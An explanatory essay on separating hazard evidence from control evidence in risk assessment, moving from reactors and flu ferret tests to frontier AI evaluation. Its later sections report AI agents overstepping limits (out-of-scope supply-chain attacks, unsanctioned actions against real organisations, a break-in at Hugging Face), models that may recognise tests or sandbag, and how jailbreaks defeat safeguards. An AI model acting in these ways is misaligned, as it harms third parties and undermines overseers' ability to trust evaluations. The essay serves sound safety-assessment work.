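# Separating hazard evidence from control evidence in assessing technological catastrophe risk

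## Hazard, control and the risk that remains

Reactor inspectors, chemical engineers and financial auditors all assess risk, which means estimating how much harm an activity is likely to cause. They tend to split the estimate into the hazard, roughly how much damage the activity would do if nobody tried to prevent it, and the controls, which are whatever people have added to prevent that damage. An activity can be safe because its hazard is small or because its controls are good, and it is hard to tell which from years without an accident alone. The difference matters because controls can decay or disappear, leaving the full hazard unchecked.

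HSA's *Hazard and Risk*, a guide from Ireland's workplace safety authority, describes using a barrier to keep people away from water spilled on a floor. The hazard remains, but the risk becomes very small. IOSH's *Understanding risk assessment*, from a professional body for safety staff, instead describes cleaning up the spill, which removes the hazard. Both measures prevent slips, but the barrier does so only while it stays up.

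The same contrast exists where an accident could be catastrophic. A nuclear reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down, and cooling pumps need electricity. If the grid fails, the plant depends on its emergency power supply. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) classes such events as "initiating events", which could lead to an accident "if plant safety systems did not intervene". Two plants may have avoided core damage for different reasons, one because its grid is very steady and the other because its emergency power is very good.

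### The terms and the formula

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) expressed risk as hazard divided by safeguards. In their example, crossing the ocean in a rowboat is very risky, but crossing the same ocean in the liner Queen Elizabeth is not. They also used the formula to show that adding safeguards can make the risk as small as one likes but never zero.

One definition of hazard covers what can go wrong and how much damage each event would do, but not how often the events happen. For weighing a danger against the protections around it, it is more useful to define hazard as a technology's capacity to cause harm if nothing stands in the way, including how often dangerous situations arise. Without the frequency, a plant that needs its emergency systems every month would count as no more hazardous than one that needs them once a century.

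A control, or safeguard, is anything added to prevent, detect or limit harm from a hazard. A demand is an occasion on which a control must work to prevent harm. A control can be active even when there is no demand on it. The testing company Intertek (2026) uses the example of a home smoke alarm, whose sensor checks the air all the time, although a demand occurs only when there is smoke from a fire. In most homes, that happens less than once a year and perhaps never. Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with the controls in place.

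A short formula connects these terms:

R = h × q × c

Here R is the residual risk, in units of harm per year, and h is the number of demands per year, meaning dangerous situations in which the controls are needed. The probability of failure on demand, q, is the chance that the controls fail in such a situation. It runs from 0, for controls that never fail, to 1, for controls that always fail or do not exist. The harm from one such failure is c. If a dangerous situation arises twice a year, the controls fail one time in a hundred, and each failure kills five people, then R is 2 × 0.01 × 5, or 0.1 deaths a year. Without controls, q would be 1 and R would be ten deaths a year, so q is the share of the uncontrolled harm that remains.

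The first two terms come from reliability engineering. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, define the frequency of hazardous events as the demand rate multiplied by the average probability of failure on demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is* (2025), which reproduces text from the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives the same product and attaches a condition: whatever causes the demand must be adequately independent of the control that has to answer it. A flood that both cuts the grid connection and drowns the generators breaks that condition. (Readers who go to the commission's text should know that its letter h stands for the resulting accident rate, and d for the demand rate.)

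The formula also works only if demands on the system can be counted. A railway signal has to be right all the time, so it has no separate occasions on which it must act. For such systems, Lundteigen and Rausand instead use the frequency of dangerous failures, since any failure may lead directly to a hazardous event.

Assessors have some freedom in where to draw the line between the technology and its controls. In a chemical plant, an ordinary process control system keeps temperature and pressure steady, and a separate safety system acts when the ordinary one fails. If the assessor treats the ordinary system as part of the plant, h is the rate at which the process drifts out of bounds despite that system. If the assessor treats it as a control, h is much larger and q much smaller. Either choice works if it is the same for both terms. This freedom is one reason some practitioners doubt that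 anyone can assess a risk with all controls removed.

Kaplan and Garrick would have objected to R. They thought the phrase "probability times consequence" was misleading because it equates an unlikely disaster with a frequent small loss. One accident in 10,000 years that kills 10,000 people and one accident a year that kills one person both average one death a year, but hardly anyone would regard them as the same. Kaplan and Garrick wanted the whole list of scenarios, with the likelihood and damage of each. This is a good reason to report c alongside R, and to work out h, q and c separately for each kind of accident before adding anything up. Their objection does not affect the comparison that follows, because c is equal on both sides.

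### Two plants with the same risk

Suppose plant A has one demand a year and controls that fail once in 10,000 demands. Plant B has one demand in 10,000 years and no controls. An accident at either plant would kill 100 people.

h × q is 1 × 1/10,000 for plant A and 1/10,000 × 1 for plant B. The expected accident rate at each plant is therefore one in 10,000 years, and R is 0.01 deaths a year. A regulator who set a limit on R alone would have to pass both plants or fail both.

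A safety system becomes less reliable when maintenance lapses. Lundteigen and Rausand note that a dangerous failure in a rarely used safety system may remain hidden for some time, which is why operators test such systems at regular intervals. The probability of failure on demand, q, is an average over the interval between tests. If a device breaks at random at a small rate of λ times a year, the chance that it is broken t years after its last test is about λt, and the average over an interval of τ years is about λτ/2. If plant A's shutdown device breaks about once a century and technicians test it every week, q is about 0.01 × (1/52) ÷ 2, or 1 in 10,000. If they fall behind and test it only every ten weeks, q rises to about 1 in 1,000.

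Plant A's expected accident rate is now one every 1,000 years, and R has risen from 0.01 to 0.1 deaths a year. Nobody on the site would notice the change, because the demand still comes once a year and the device still almost always works. HSE's *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide for chemical and other major-hazard plants from Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that failures discovered after a major incident often surprise senior managers who "sincerely believed that the controls were functioning as designed".

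The same lapse does not affect plant B, which has no controls to neglect. But if a new raw material or a faster process makes dangerous situations there ten times as frequent, B also moves to one accident in 1,000 years. With the same increase, A's risk would rise by the same factor, because h multiplies the risk at both plants. Control failure alone can raise the risk only at A, because q cannot exceed 1 and is already 1 at B. If A's controls stopped working altogether, it would have an accident every year, 10,000 times the original rate.

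An inspector with one day at each plant should look for different evidence at each. At A, the small number is q, so the inspector should check the test logs and results, the repair backlog, and whether any single fault could disable everything at once. Engineers grade safety functions by "safety integrity level", and by Lundteigen and Rausand's figures a level 2 function cuts the demand rate by a factor of 100 to 1,000. Plant A relies on a factor of 10,000, which is a demanding claim. At B, the small number is h, and maintenance records have no bearing on it. Nobody has watched the plant for 10,000 years, so the claim that a dangerous situation arises only once in that time must rest on an analysis of the process. The inspector should ask how the analysts reached that figure and what has changed at the plant since then.

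The plants would also benefit from different improvements. At B, even a control that failed one time in ten would cut the risk tenfold. Making A's controls ten times more reliable would probably be hard, and reducing the number of demands on them may well be cheaper.

### Why accident counts cannot separate the two plants

The plants would look alike even after many years of records, and the rarity of accidents is only part of the reason.

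If demands arrive at random at a rate of h a year, and each gets past the controls with probability q, then accidents arrive at random at a rate of hq a year. The probability of exactly n accidents in T years is

P(n) = e^(−hqT) × (hqT)^n / n!

The terms h and q appear in this expression only as a product, so any two plants with the same product give every possible accident count the same probability. In a million years each of the two plants would have about 100 accidents, and the counts alone would give a statistician no reason to change the odds on which plant was which.

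Many other pairs fit the same record as A and B.

| Demands | Chance that controls fail on demand | Accidents expected | Accidents expected if the controls stop working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 a year | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 years | 100 a year |
| 1 a year (plant A) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 a year |
| 1 in 100 years | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 100 years |
| 1 in 10,000 years (plant B) | 1 (no controls) | 1 in 10,000 years | 1 in 10,000 years |

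An assessor cannot determine from the accident count which row of this table applies, and the last column shows how much that matters. Trends have the same problem. If a technology becomes ten times as hazardous while its controls become ten times as good, the accident rate stays flat, even though the technology has moved part of the way towards the next row up and a failure of its controls would now do ten times as much harm.

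The harm term c is easier to estimate, at least in principle, because accident records usually include the damage, which can be totalled and divided by the number of accidents. Investigating a single accident can also reveal more than the accident count does. Investigators would find a failed control at plant A and none at plant B, but one failed control does not show how many earlier demands the controls at A had met.

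Measuring either term directly does distinguish the plants. One way is to count demands, including those that the controls dealt with. After five years, the count at plant A will be about five, with less than one chance in a hundred that it is still zero. At plant B, the chance of seeing even one demand in that time is about 1 in 2,000. Counting accidents would not distinguish the plants even after a million years. If the accident rate were known, dividing it by the measured h would also give q, but it is seldom known well enough for that. *Thinking about process safety indicators* (Hopkins, 2009) pointed out that catastrophic accidents are too rare at any one site to serve as an indicator there. An assessor therefore generally has to measure both h and q.

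### What makes a good indicator of each

Several fields already measure the two separately, using their own terms. In financial auditing, the American standard, PCAOB's *AS 1101*, and the Singaporean one, ISCA's *SSA 315 (Revised August 2021)* (2021), distinguish inherent risk from control risk. Inherent risk is the chance of a serious misstatement in the accounts "before consideration of any related controls", and control risk is the chance that the company's own checks fail to stop it. In nuclear oversight, NRC's *ROP Framework* directs inspectors to whatever could trigger an accident, mitigate its effects or make its consequences worse, which is close to h, q and c. For pipelines and chemical plants, UKOPA (2025), an association of British pipeline operators, lists process upsets and demands on safety systems as things to count, alongside the inspection and maintenance of instruments and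 alarms. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposed pairing "key risk indicators", such as a model's performance on particular tasks, with "key control indicators", such as how well containment measures work.

A hazard indicator should come from a point upstream of the controls. Otherwise good controls will lower it and make a dangerous technology look mild. The nuclear indicators are a fair model. NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* includes a count of unplanned scrams, which are sudden reactor shutdowns, per 7,000 hours of operation. A typical plant runs for about that long in a year, so the indicator has roughly the same unit as h. A scram counts even if every safety system works perfectly afterwards. More than three scrams per 7,000 hours bring closer attention from the regulator,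 and more than 25 put the plant in the unacceptable performance band. A count of radioactive releases would be a much worse measure of hazard, because a release happens only after several controls have failed.

A control indicator should measure how often the control would fail if needed, using evidence from real demands or realistic tests. For emergency power, the NRC adds the system's unavailability to its unreliability over the previous twelve quarters. Adding the two makes sense because a generator that is out for repair is as useless during a grid failure as one that fails to start. The sum does not include the number of grid failures in the period.

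Many common indicators fall short of this standard. Hopkins reviewed the measures in the HSE guide and found that they covered different things under the same labels. The proportion of alarm tests that staff carry out on schedule measures activity, and a plant could score perfectly on it while many of the alarms failed their tests. The proportion of alarms that fail when tested measures the equipment. Both matter for q in the maintenance formula above, because the schedule determines τ and the test failures are evidence about λ. The guide also suggests counting the alarms that fail in use. Like the accident count, this number is in general a product of the demands on the alarms and their failure probability, so in a year with no demands it will be zero however bad the alarms are. Dividing it by the number of demands would give an estimate of q.

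Under the HSE guide, each control system should have a "leading" indicator from routine checks and a "lagging" indicator from incidents. Both measure the controls rather than the hazard, so a plant's operators could have a full set of indicators and still not know how often the process enters a dangerous state.

The AI proposals have the same problem. Campos and colleagues' examples of control indicators include a model's score on a benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards, and the number of jailbroken interactions per month once the model is in use. The benchmark score measures how well the safeguards work when the model is attacked, although its value depends on how closely the test prompts resemble what real attackers try. The monthly number is again a product, the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, so it can fall because the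 safeguards have improved or because fewer people are attacking the model. A developer would need to know the number of attempts to tell which.

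## Testing how dangerous a technology is without its safeguards

A direct way to measure a hazard is to test the technology without its controls. This is usually too dangerous to try on a working reactor, but it is feasible where a small, contained test can represent the real danger.

Influenza researchers test how easily a virus spreads using ferrets, because ferrets catch human flu viruses and develop similar symptoms. A researcher infects one ferret, puts a healthy one in the next cage, where it breathes the same air, and waits to see whether it catches the virus. In the basic version of the test, the healthy ferret gets no drug or other protection. The share of exposed animals that catch the virus is called the attack rate. It measures only one part of the hazard, how easily the virus spreads, and not how ill the virus makes people or how often an outbreak would start.

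A ferret result is useful only if it predicts something about humans. Buhnerkempe, Gostic and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans*, compiled 240 estimates of flu transmission in the two species. They compared the average attack rates of different subtypes, such as H1N1 and H5N1, and found that the ferret rates explained 66% of the variation in the human rates. The ferret rates were usually higher, so they are better for ranking viruses than for predicting a human attack rate. The 66% figure is for ferrets in neighbouring cages. When the animals shared a cage, which looks like the more thorough exposure, the relationship was not statistically significant.

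Those averages pool many experiments, but the first assessment of a new strain may rest on only one. The largest experiment that Buhnerkempe and colleagues found used 12 ferrets. They calculated that if a virus infects four in five exposed ferrets, researchers would need to test more than 30 animals before they could confidently group it with the strains that spread steadily among people. Even after pooling results from 42 ferrets, they could not classify H7N9, a bird flu that does not spread steadily among people.

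In *Robustness of the Ferret Model for Influenza Risk Assessment Studies* (Belser, Lau and colleagues, 2022), 11 laboratories ran the same test on the same two viruses, with four pairs of ferrets for each virus. The 2009 pandemic strain infected 35 of 44 exposed animals (79.5%), and a bird strain infected 6 of 43 (14.0%). The pooled results clearly separate the two viruses, but individual laboratories varied. In one, the bird strain infected three of four animals, and in two others the pandemic strain infected only two of four. Some of this variation is chance, because even if the true rate is 79.5%, about one laboratory in five will see two infections or fewer. Belser and colleagues concluded that three laboratories would have to agree before anyone could be confident that a virus spreads well, and five for confidence that it spreads poorly.

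### The same design for an AI model

Developers usually release frontier AI models with several safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs called classifiers scan requests and answers and block those that look harmful. A hazard test needs a model without these protections. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) calls this the pre-mitigation model and defines it as a version trained to answer all requests. Switching off the classifiers is simpler, but it leaves any trained refusals in place. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, switched off developers' classifiers for a set of hacking tests in 2026. OpenAI, which made one of the models, described the purpose as "to measure underlying capability".

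Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers narrow a broad worry, such as cyberattacks, to a specific route to harm, and have experts on that threat design the test tasks. AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the AI model starts without login credentials and must gain administrative control of the research systems. AISI planted no route for it to find and gave it no instructions beyond the objective.

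A model may fail a test because it cannot do the task or because the testers gave it too little time, poor tools or a badly worded prompt. Testers therefore have to try to draw out its full ability, which AI researchers call elicitation. One simple step is to let the model run for longer. In an earlier test, AISI tracked how many steps of a simulated 32-step attack each model completed as it processed more text, up to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. AISI has also found that raising the limits on computing changes both the measured capability and how fast the most advanced models appear to improve. A score from a tightly limited test is therefore best read as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

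AISI published the Zero Energy results in December 2026. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never succeeded. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 78%. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the test. AISI described the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities.

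A test that one model always fails and its successor always passes gives little warning of the change, but tasks of graded difficulty give more. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reports that the success rate on its easy challenges rose from 14% for Sol to 63% for Astra, and on its medium ones from 15% to 30%.

The last step is to compare what people can do with and without the model. If 100 novices attempt a harmful project each year, and two succeed unaided while six would succeed with the pre-mitigation model's help, the model accounts for four of the six successes. This assumes that the number of attempts stays the same, which it may not. Clymer and colleagues therefore estimate how the chance of success grows with the time a novice puts in and how much time novices are willing to spend. A model that cuts a two-year project to two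 months could raise the risk even if it didn't improve the odds for people willing to spend two years, because far more people would spend two months on it.

Removing safeguards also makes the test more dangerous. In the 2026 tests with classifiers off, AISI gave the models open internet access because a human attacker would have it. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, and some of them took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, which is safer but less like the conditions a real attacker would have.

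### How a refusal can look like inability

Suppose 100 people a year ask a model for help with a dangerous project, and the model could help 80 of them succeed but is trained to refuse 90% of such requests. If testers remove the refusals, they will record 80 successes in 100 attempts. If they leave the refusals in, the model will answer only ten requests, and the testers will record eight successes and underestimate its capability.

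A second team then evaluates the safeguards. It correctly finds that refusals stop all but 10% of dangerous requests, so it multiplies the hazard figure by 0.1.

| | Refusals removed for the hazard test | Refusals left in |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded hazard, in successes a year | 80 | 8 |
| Share of requests that refusals let through | 10% | 10% |
| Estimated successes with refusals working | 8 | 0.8 |
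| Estimated successes if refusals stop working | 80 | 8 |

The middle column is right. The right-hand column counts the refusals twice, first in the hazard figure and again in the risk estimate, so the estimate is a tenth of what it should be. Neither team has made an arithmetical mistake, and each could defend its own number.

The false hazard figure can also do harm before anyone uses it in a calculation. A developer who believed that the model could help only eight people in 100 might skip further safeguards, or even publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Outsiders could then train the model to stop refusing, and the number of successes could rise to 80 a year.

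Testers who have only the ordinary model can partly correct for this by counting refusals separately from failures. In the example, the model succeeded with eight of the ten requests it answered, which gives the right figure of 80%. But this works only if the answered requests are typical. A model will probably refuse the most dangerous requests most often, and those may also be the hardest.

### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

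The best public example of the comparison with unaided people is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The experimenters randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 with their safety classifiers off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

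Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%. The result is therefore compatible with AI more than doubling a novice's chance of success or reducing it.

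The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they observed in the internet group, a trial of this size would miss a true doubling of the odds of success about two-thirds of the time.

The experiment's other measures give some sign of an effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the experimenters divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the AI group did better on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The experimenters had not planned this analysis, so it deserves less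 weight than the main result.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make novices several times better at this kind of work, but much weaker evidence that they made no difference. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to one. Users with more practice or newer models might do better.

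### Tasks that miss the bottleneck

A harmful project usually has several stages, and a test covers only some of them. If every stage has to succeed, the project's chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so the relative improvements from AI multiply too. Suppose novices succeed at one stage 90% of the time without AI and 95% with it, and at another stage 2% of the time without AI and 10% with it. A test of the first stage would show an improvement of about 6%, but the project as a whole would be more than five times as likely to succeed. In a different project, a test might show a large improvement at a stage that was never the main obstacle, while the hardest stage stayed just as hard.

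Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so their trial could not show whether AI helps anyone obtain them. They also simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Even within the laboratory, it was hard to predict where novices would get stuck. The experimenters had expected cell culture to be difficult, because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The later tasks were much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested.

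Written tests can miss the bottleneck. The models in the trial had scored well on biology benchmarks, but experts tend to write those questions in technical language, and a novice may not know what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one. The ferret researchers could compare their test with decades of real human outbreaks, which is how they learned that transmission between neighbouring cages is more predictive than transmission within a shared cage. AI testers have no comparable record of catastrophes to check their tasks against, so they have to rely on trials like this one.

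Zero Energy also has gaps. The network had automated protection but no security staff watching for intruders, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. Getting past one of these missing barriers might be the hardest part of a real attack. On the other hand, Help Net Security reports that AISI thinks the models could do better with a larger budget, better supporting software or a human steering them.

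The network's automated protection is also a control, although it belongs to the target and not to the AI developer. AISI left it on, so the results already include any effect it had. An analyst who lowered a risk estimate based on these results to account for the protection that companies install on their computers would count that protection twice.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a ferret, an AI model may pick up signs that it is in an experiment. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent, a model that can act on a computer by itself, into an isolated environment. The agent identified AISI and one of the human operators by name, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this could behave well because it has noticed that it is being tested.

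How much this distorts a result depends on how often the model recognises a test and what it does then. Let r be the share of runs in which it recognises the test, b its rate of bad behaviour in those runs and a its rate in the others. The measured rate m is

m = r × b + (1 − r) × a

If the model recognises three tests in four and always behaves well when it does, a measured rate of 5% means that it misbehaves in 20% of the runs it doesn't recognise. But recognition can also raise the measured rate. A model that is less careful in simulations, because nobody can get hurt, might misbehave in 30% of the runs it recognises and 2% of the others, for a measured rate of 23%. This calculation is of limited practical use because the share of tests a model recognises is hard to measure. Testers can read the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model may notice without writing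 anything down. Testers can also ask the model to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. If it does no better than chance, recognition is less of a concern.

In tests of ability, the problem mostly affects how to interpret failures. A model might deliberately fail at a task it can do, which researchers call sandbagging, but it cannot break into a hardened network without the ability to do so. Zero Energy is therefore solid evidence of what the Astra models can do in that setting, whatever they believed about it. It is less certain that Sol did as well as it could.

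Tests of what a model chooses to do are more vulnerable, as an AISI result from September 2026 illustrates. AISI gave OpenAI models a security test in a simulated environment with their classifiers off, and recorded whether they attacked software outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack (inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated that as approval.

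AISI said the main limitation of the result was that Astra may have acted differently because it had recognized the simulation. The figure also reflects both willingness and skill, because it counts only completed attacks. Skill is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Astra also engaged in various unsanctioned attack activities at a higher rate than the two older models.

OpenAI's own test ranked the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI modelled the test on an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke out of an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test checks whether a model stays within its limits when given a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI reports that, without the safeguards used in deployment, Sol overstepped in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Different tests will give different rates, but a reversed ranking suggests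 that the tendency to overstep depends heavily on the situation. Astra's training may have taught it to behave well in situations like the July incident without changing its behaviour as much elsewhere. Astra may also have recognised one of the tests more often than the other. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

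### Whether training counts as part of the model or as a control

An AI model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, or to stay within its instructions, comes from training. Like a chemical plant's ordinary process control system, it can reasonably count either as part of the technology or as a control.

Clymer and colleagues treat refusal training as a control. They list it as a safeguard alongside classifiers and account bans, and their pre-mitigation model does not have it. This suits the threat of human misuse, because people who want the model's help will look for ways around its refusals, and anyone who stole the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing. It also fits OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which describes Astra's hacking ability as what the model can do with the right tools and access.

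The case for treating safety training as part of the technology is strongest when the worry is that the model will do harm on its own initiative. The model's tendencies then determine how often dangerous situations arise, which belongs in h. There is also no neutral version to test instead, because training shapes the behaviour even of a model that answers every request. That model's tendencies when working alone may differ from those of the model people use.

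The two answers give the same residual risk if the assessor uses one of them throughout. Suppose a model faces 1,000 situations a year in which breaking its instructions would help it finish a task. It would break them in 400 of these situations without the relevant training, and it does so in 50 with the training. A monitoring system misses one case in ten.

| Treatment of the training | Cases a year before controls (h) | Chance that controls fail (q) | Cases a year that get through |
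|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the technology | 50 | 0.1 | 5 |
| A control | 400 | 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.0125 | 5 |
| Both | 50 | 0.0125 | 0.625 |
| Neither | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |

In the second row, 0.125 is the share of cases that remain after training, 50 out of 400. The third row counts the effect of training twice and understates the risk by a factor of eight, while the fourth omits it and overstates the risk by the same factor. Both correct rows assume that the monitor is equally good at catching the cases that remain after training and the cases that training removes. If training removes mainly the clumsy attempts, the monitor will miss more than one in ten of those that remain.

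The first two rows show the same risk today but different risks if the controls failed. The first gives an expected 50 cases a year without the monitor. The second gives 400 without either the monitor or the training. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, but much less to one whose model stays on well-guarded servers.

In practice, the way a test is run often determines what counts as part of the technology and what counts as a safeguard. AISI switched off Astra's classifiers but left its training in place, so the 29.2% figure reflects the model with that training. An assessor can still lower the figure to account for the classifiers, the isolation of the model and any monitoring, because the test did not include them. But the assessor should not lower it again because OpenAI trained Astra to stay within its limits, since the figure already reflects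 that training.

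## Testing how well the safeguards work

Hazard tests are done with the safeguards removed, so measuring how often the safeguards fail takes a separate test. For a plant's shutdown system, that means estimating q, the probability of failure on demand. Real demands are usually too rare to wait for, so technicians create an artificial one, called a proof test. They might push a pressure sensor's reading above its limit and check that the valve at the other end of the system closes.

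*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) defines λ in q = λτ/2, the formula from the two-plant example, as the rate of dangerous failures that nobody detects between tests. Engineers can estimate λ by pooling test records. If 50 identical valves have each served for ten years, and tests have found five failures, the estimate is 5/500, or 0.01 a year. The share of tests that find a fault is about twice q, because each test comes at the end of an interval, when the device is most likely to have broken.

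A proof test can also miss faults. Suppose plant A's weekly test checks that the valve moves but not that it seals, and that one dangerous fault in ten is a bad seal. Those faults arise at a rate of 0.001 a year and remain until the valve is overhauled, every 20 years. They add 0.001 × 20 ÷ 2, or 1 in 100, to q. The plant's managers would believe that q was 1 in 10,000, and running the same test more often would still miss the bad seals.

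The same problem arises when the control is a person. Chambers helped assess risk studies from British fuel depots after the 2005 explosion at Buncefield. A protective layer has to detect the danger, decide what to do and act, but he found that claims about operators often covered only detection. Britain's workplace safety regulator also refused to count an operator who relied on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm as a separate safeguard.

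The international standard IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, its counterpart for chemical plants and similar industries, sort safety functions into four integrity levels. The levels are based on q or, for functions in constant use, on the rate of dangerous failures.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand (q) | Dangerous failures per hour, if in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
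| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

Plant A's shutdown device, at 1 in 10,000, is on the boundary between levels 3 and 4. An ordinary process control system does not reach level 1. According to Chambers, engineers applying IEC 61511 can credit such a system with cutting risk only by a factor of less than ten, and they cannot assume that it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years).

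### What a run without failures can show

Suppose a safeguard passes n trials in a row. If it fails each trial independently with probability q, the chance of a clean run is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so the bound is about 3/n. Showing that q is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so supporting the same claim would take about 4,700 trials.

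At plant A, a q of 1 in 10,000 means that about 1 weekly test in 5,000 would find a fault. Confirming this at the plant alone would take 15,000 tests without a fault, or 288 years. A hundred plants with the same device could run that many tests in just under three years, but pooling their records assumes that they all maintain the device equally well. Chambers lists sources of reliability data, from records of the same process on the same site down to unsupported published figures. The further down the list an engineer goes, the more the claim depends on the sites being alike.

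The 3/n rule also assumes that the trials represent the demands the safeguard will face. This is reasonable for a valve, because the pressure isn't normally chosen to make it fail. But someone attacking an AI model looks for requests on which its safeguards fail. If a model refuses 3,000 versions of one attack, the tester has learned a lot about that attack but perhaps very little about how the model will respond to a different one.

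### Why testers measure effort

AI developers often report a pass rate, the share of attacks that a model resists. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking-related jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The source of the test prompts affects how much of that gap reflects better safeguards. For the fixed jailbreak tests in Astra's system card, OpenAI used prompts that other AI models had written to defeat its earlier models, so it says it expected those models to score lower. Half of the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, a sensible check that Astra had not just learned to resist one attacker model. But Astra would probably also score lower on a new set of prompts written to defeat it.

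A pass rate also overstates how strong safeguards are against someone who can try again. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and a 90% chance in 26. To account for repeated attempts, OpenAI ran a second test in which the model passes only if it resists every attack in a series, and reported results for series of different lengths.

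Assessors can instead measure how much time or money it takes to defeat the safeguards, then compare the result with what attackers are likely to spend. Clymer and colleagues propose giving each tester a set of harmful requests and recording how many they get the model to answer over time. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards). Account bans would interrupt the test, so testers keep their accounts, and the developer adds the time a real attacker would lose to each ban. A separate team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts.

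The result of a safeguard test depends on who the testers are. A developer following the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) first states what the safeguards must prevent, ideally naming the attackers it has in mind and any assumptions about them. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. They want testers who are more competent on average than these attackers, with comparable resources and a good reason to try hard. If a weaker team fails to defeat the safeguards, a stronger attacker might still succeed.

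An attacker's skill can make a large difference. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a press release from an AI security nonprofit, describes tests for universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests. Of 1,000 randomly assembled attacks on xAI's model Grok 4.5, 63 (6.3%) were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 attacks (77%) that experts had helped to design.

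The principles also call for outside parties to run the tests or check the developer's evidence. AISI is one such tester. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 article originally from the New York Times, describes AISI's staff of about 100 from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. AISI's red team, which attacks the safeguards, passes its findings to the developers, who try to fix the weaknesses.

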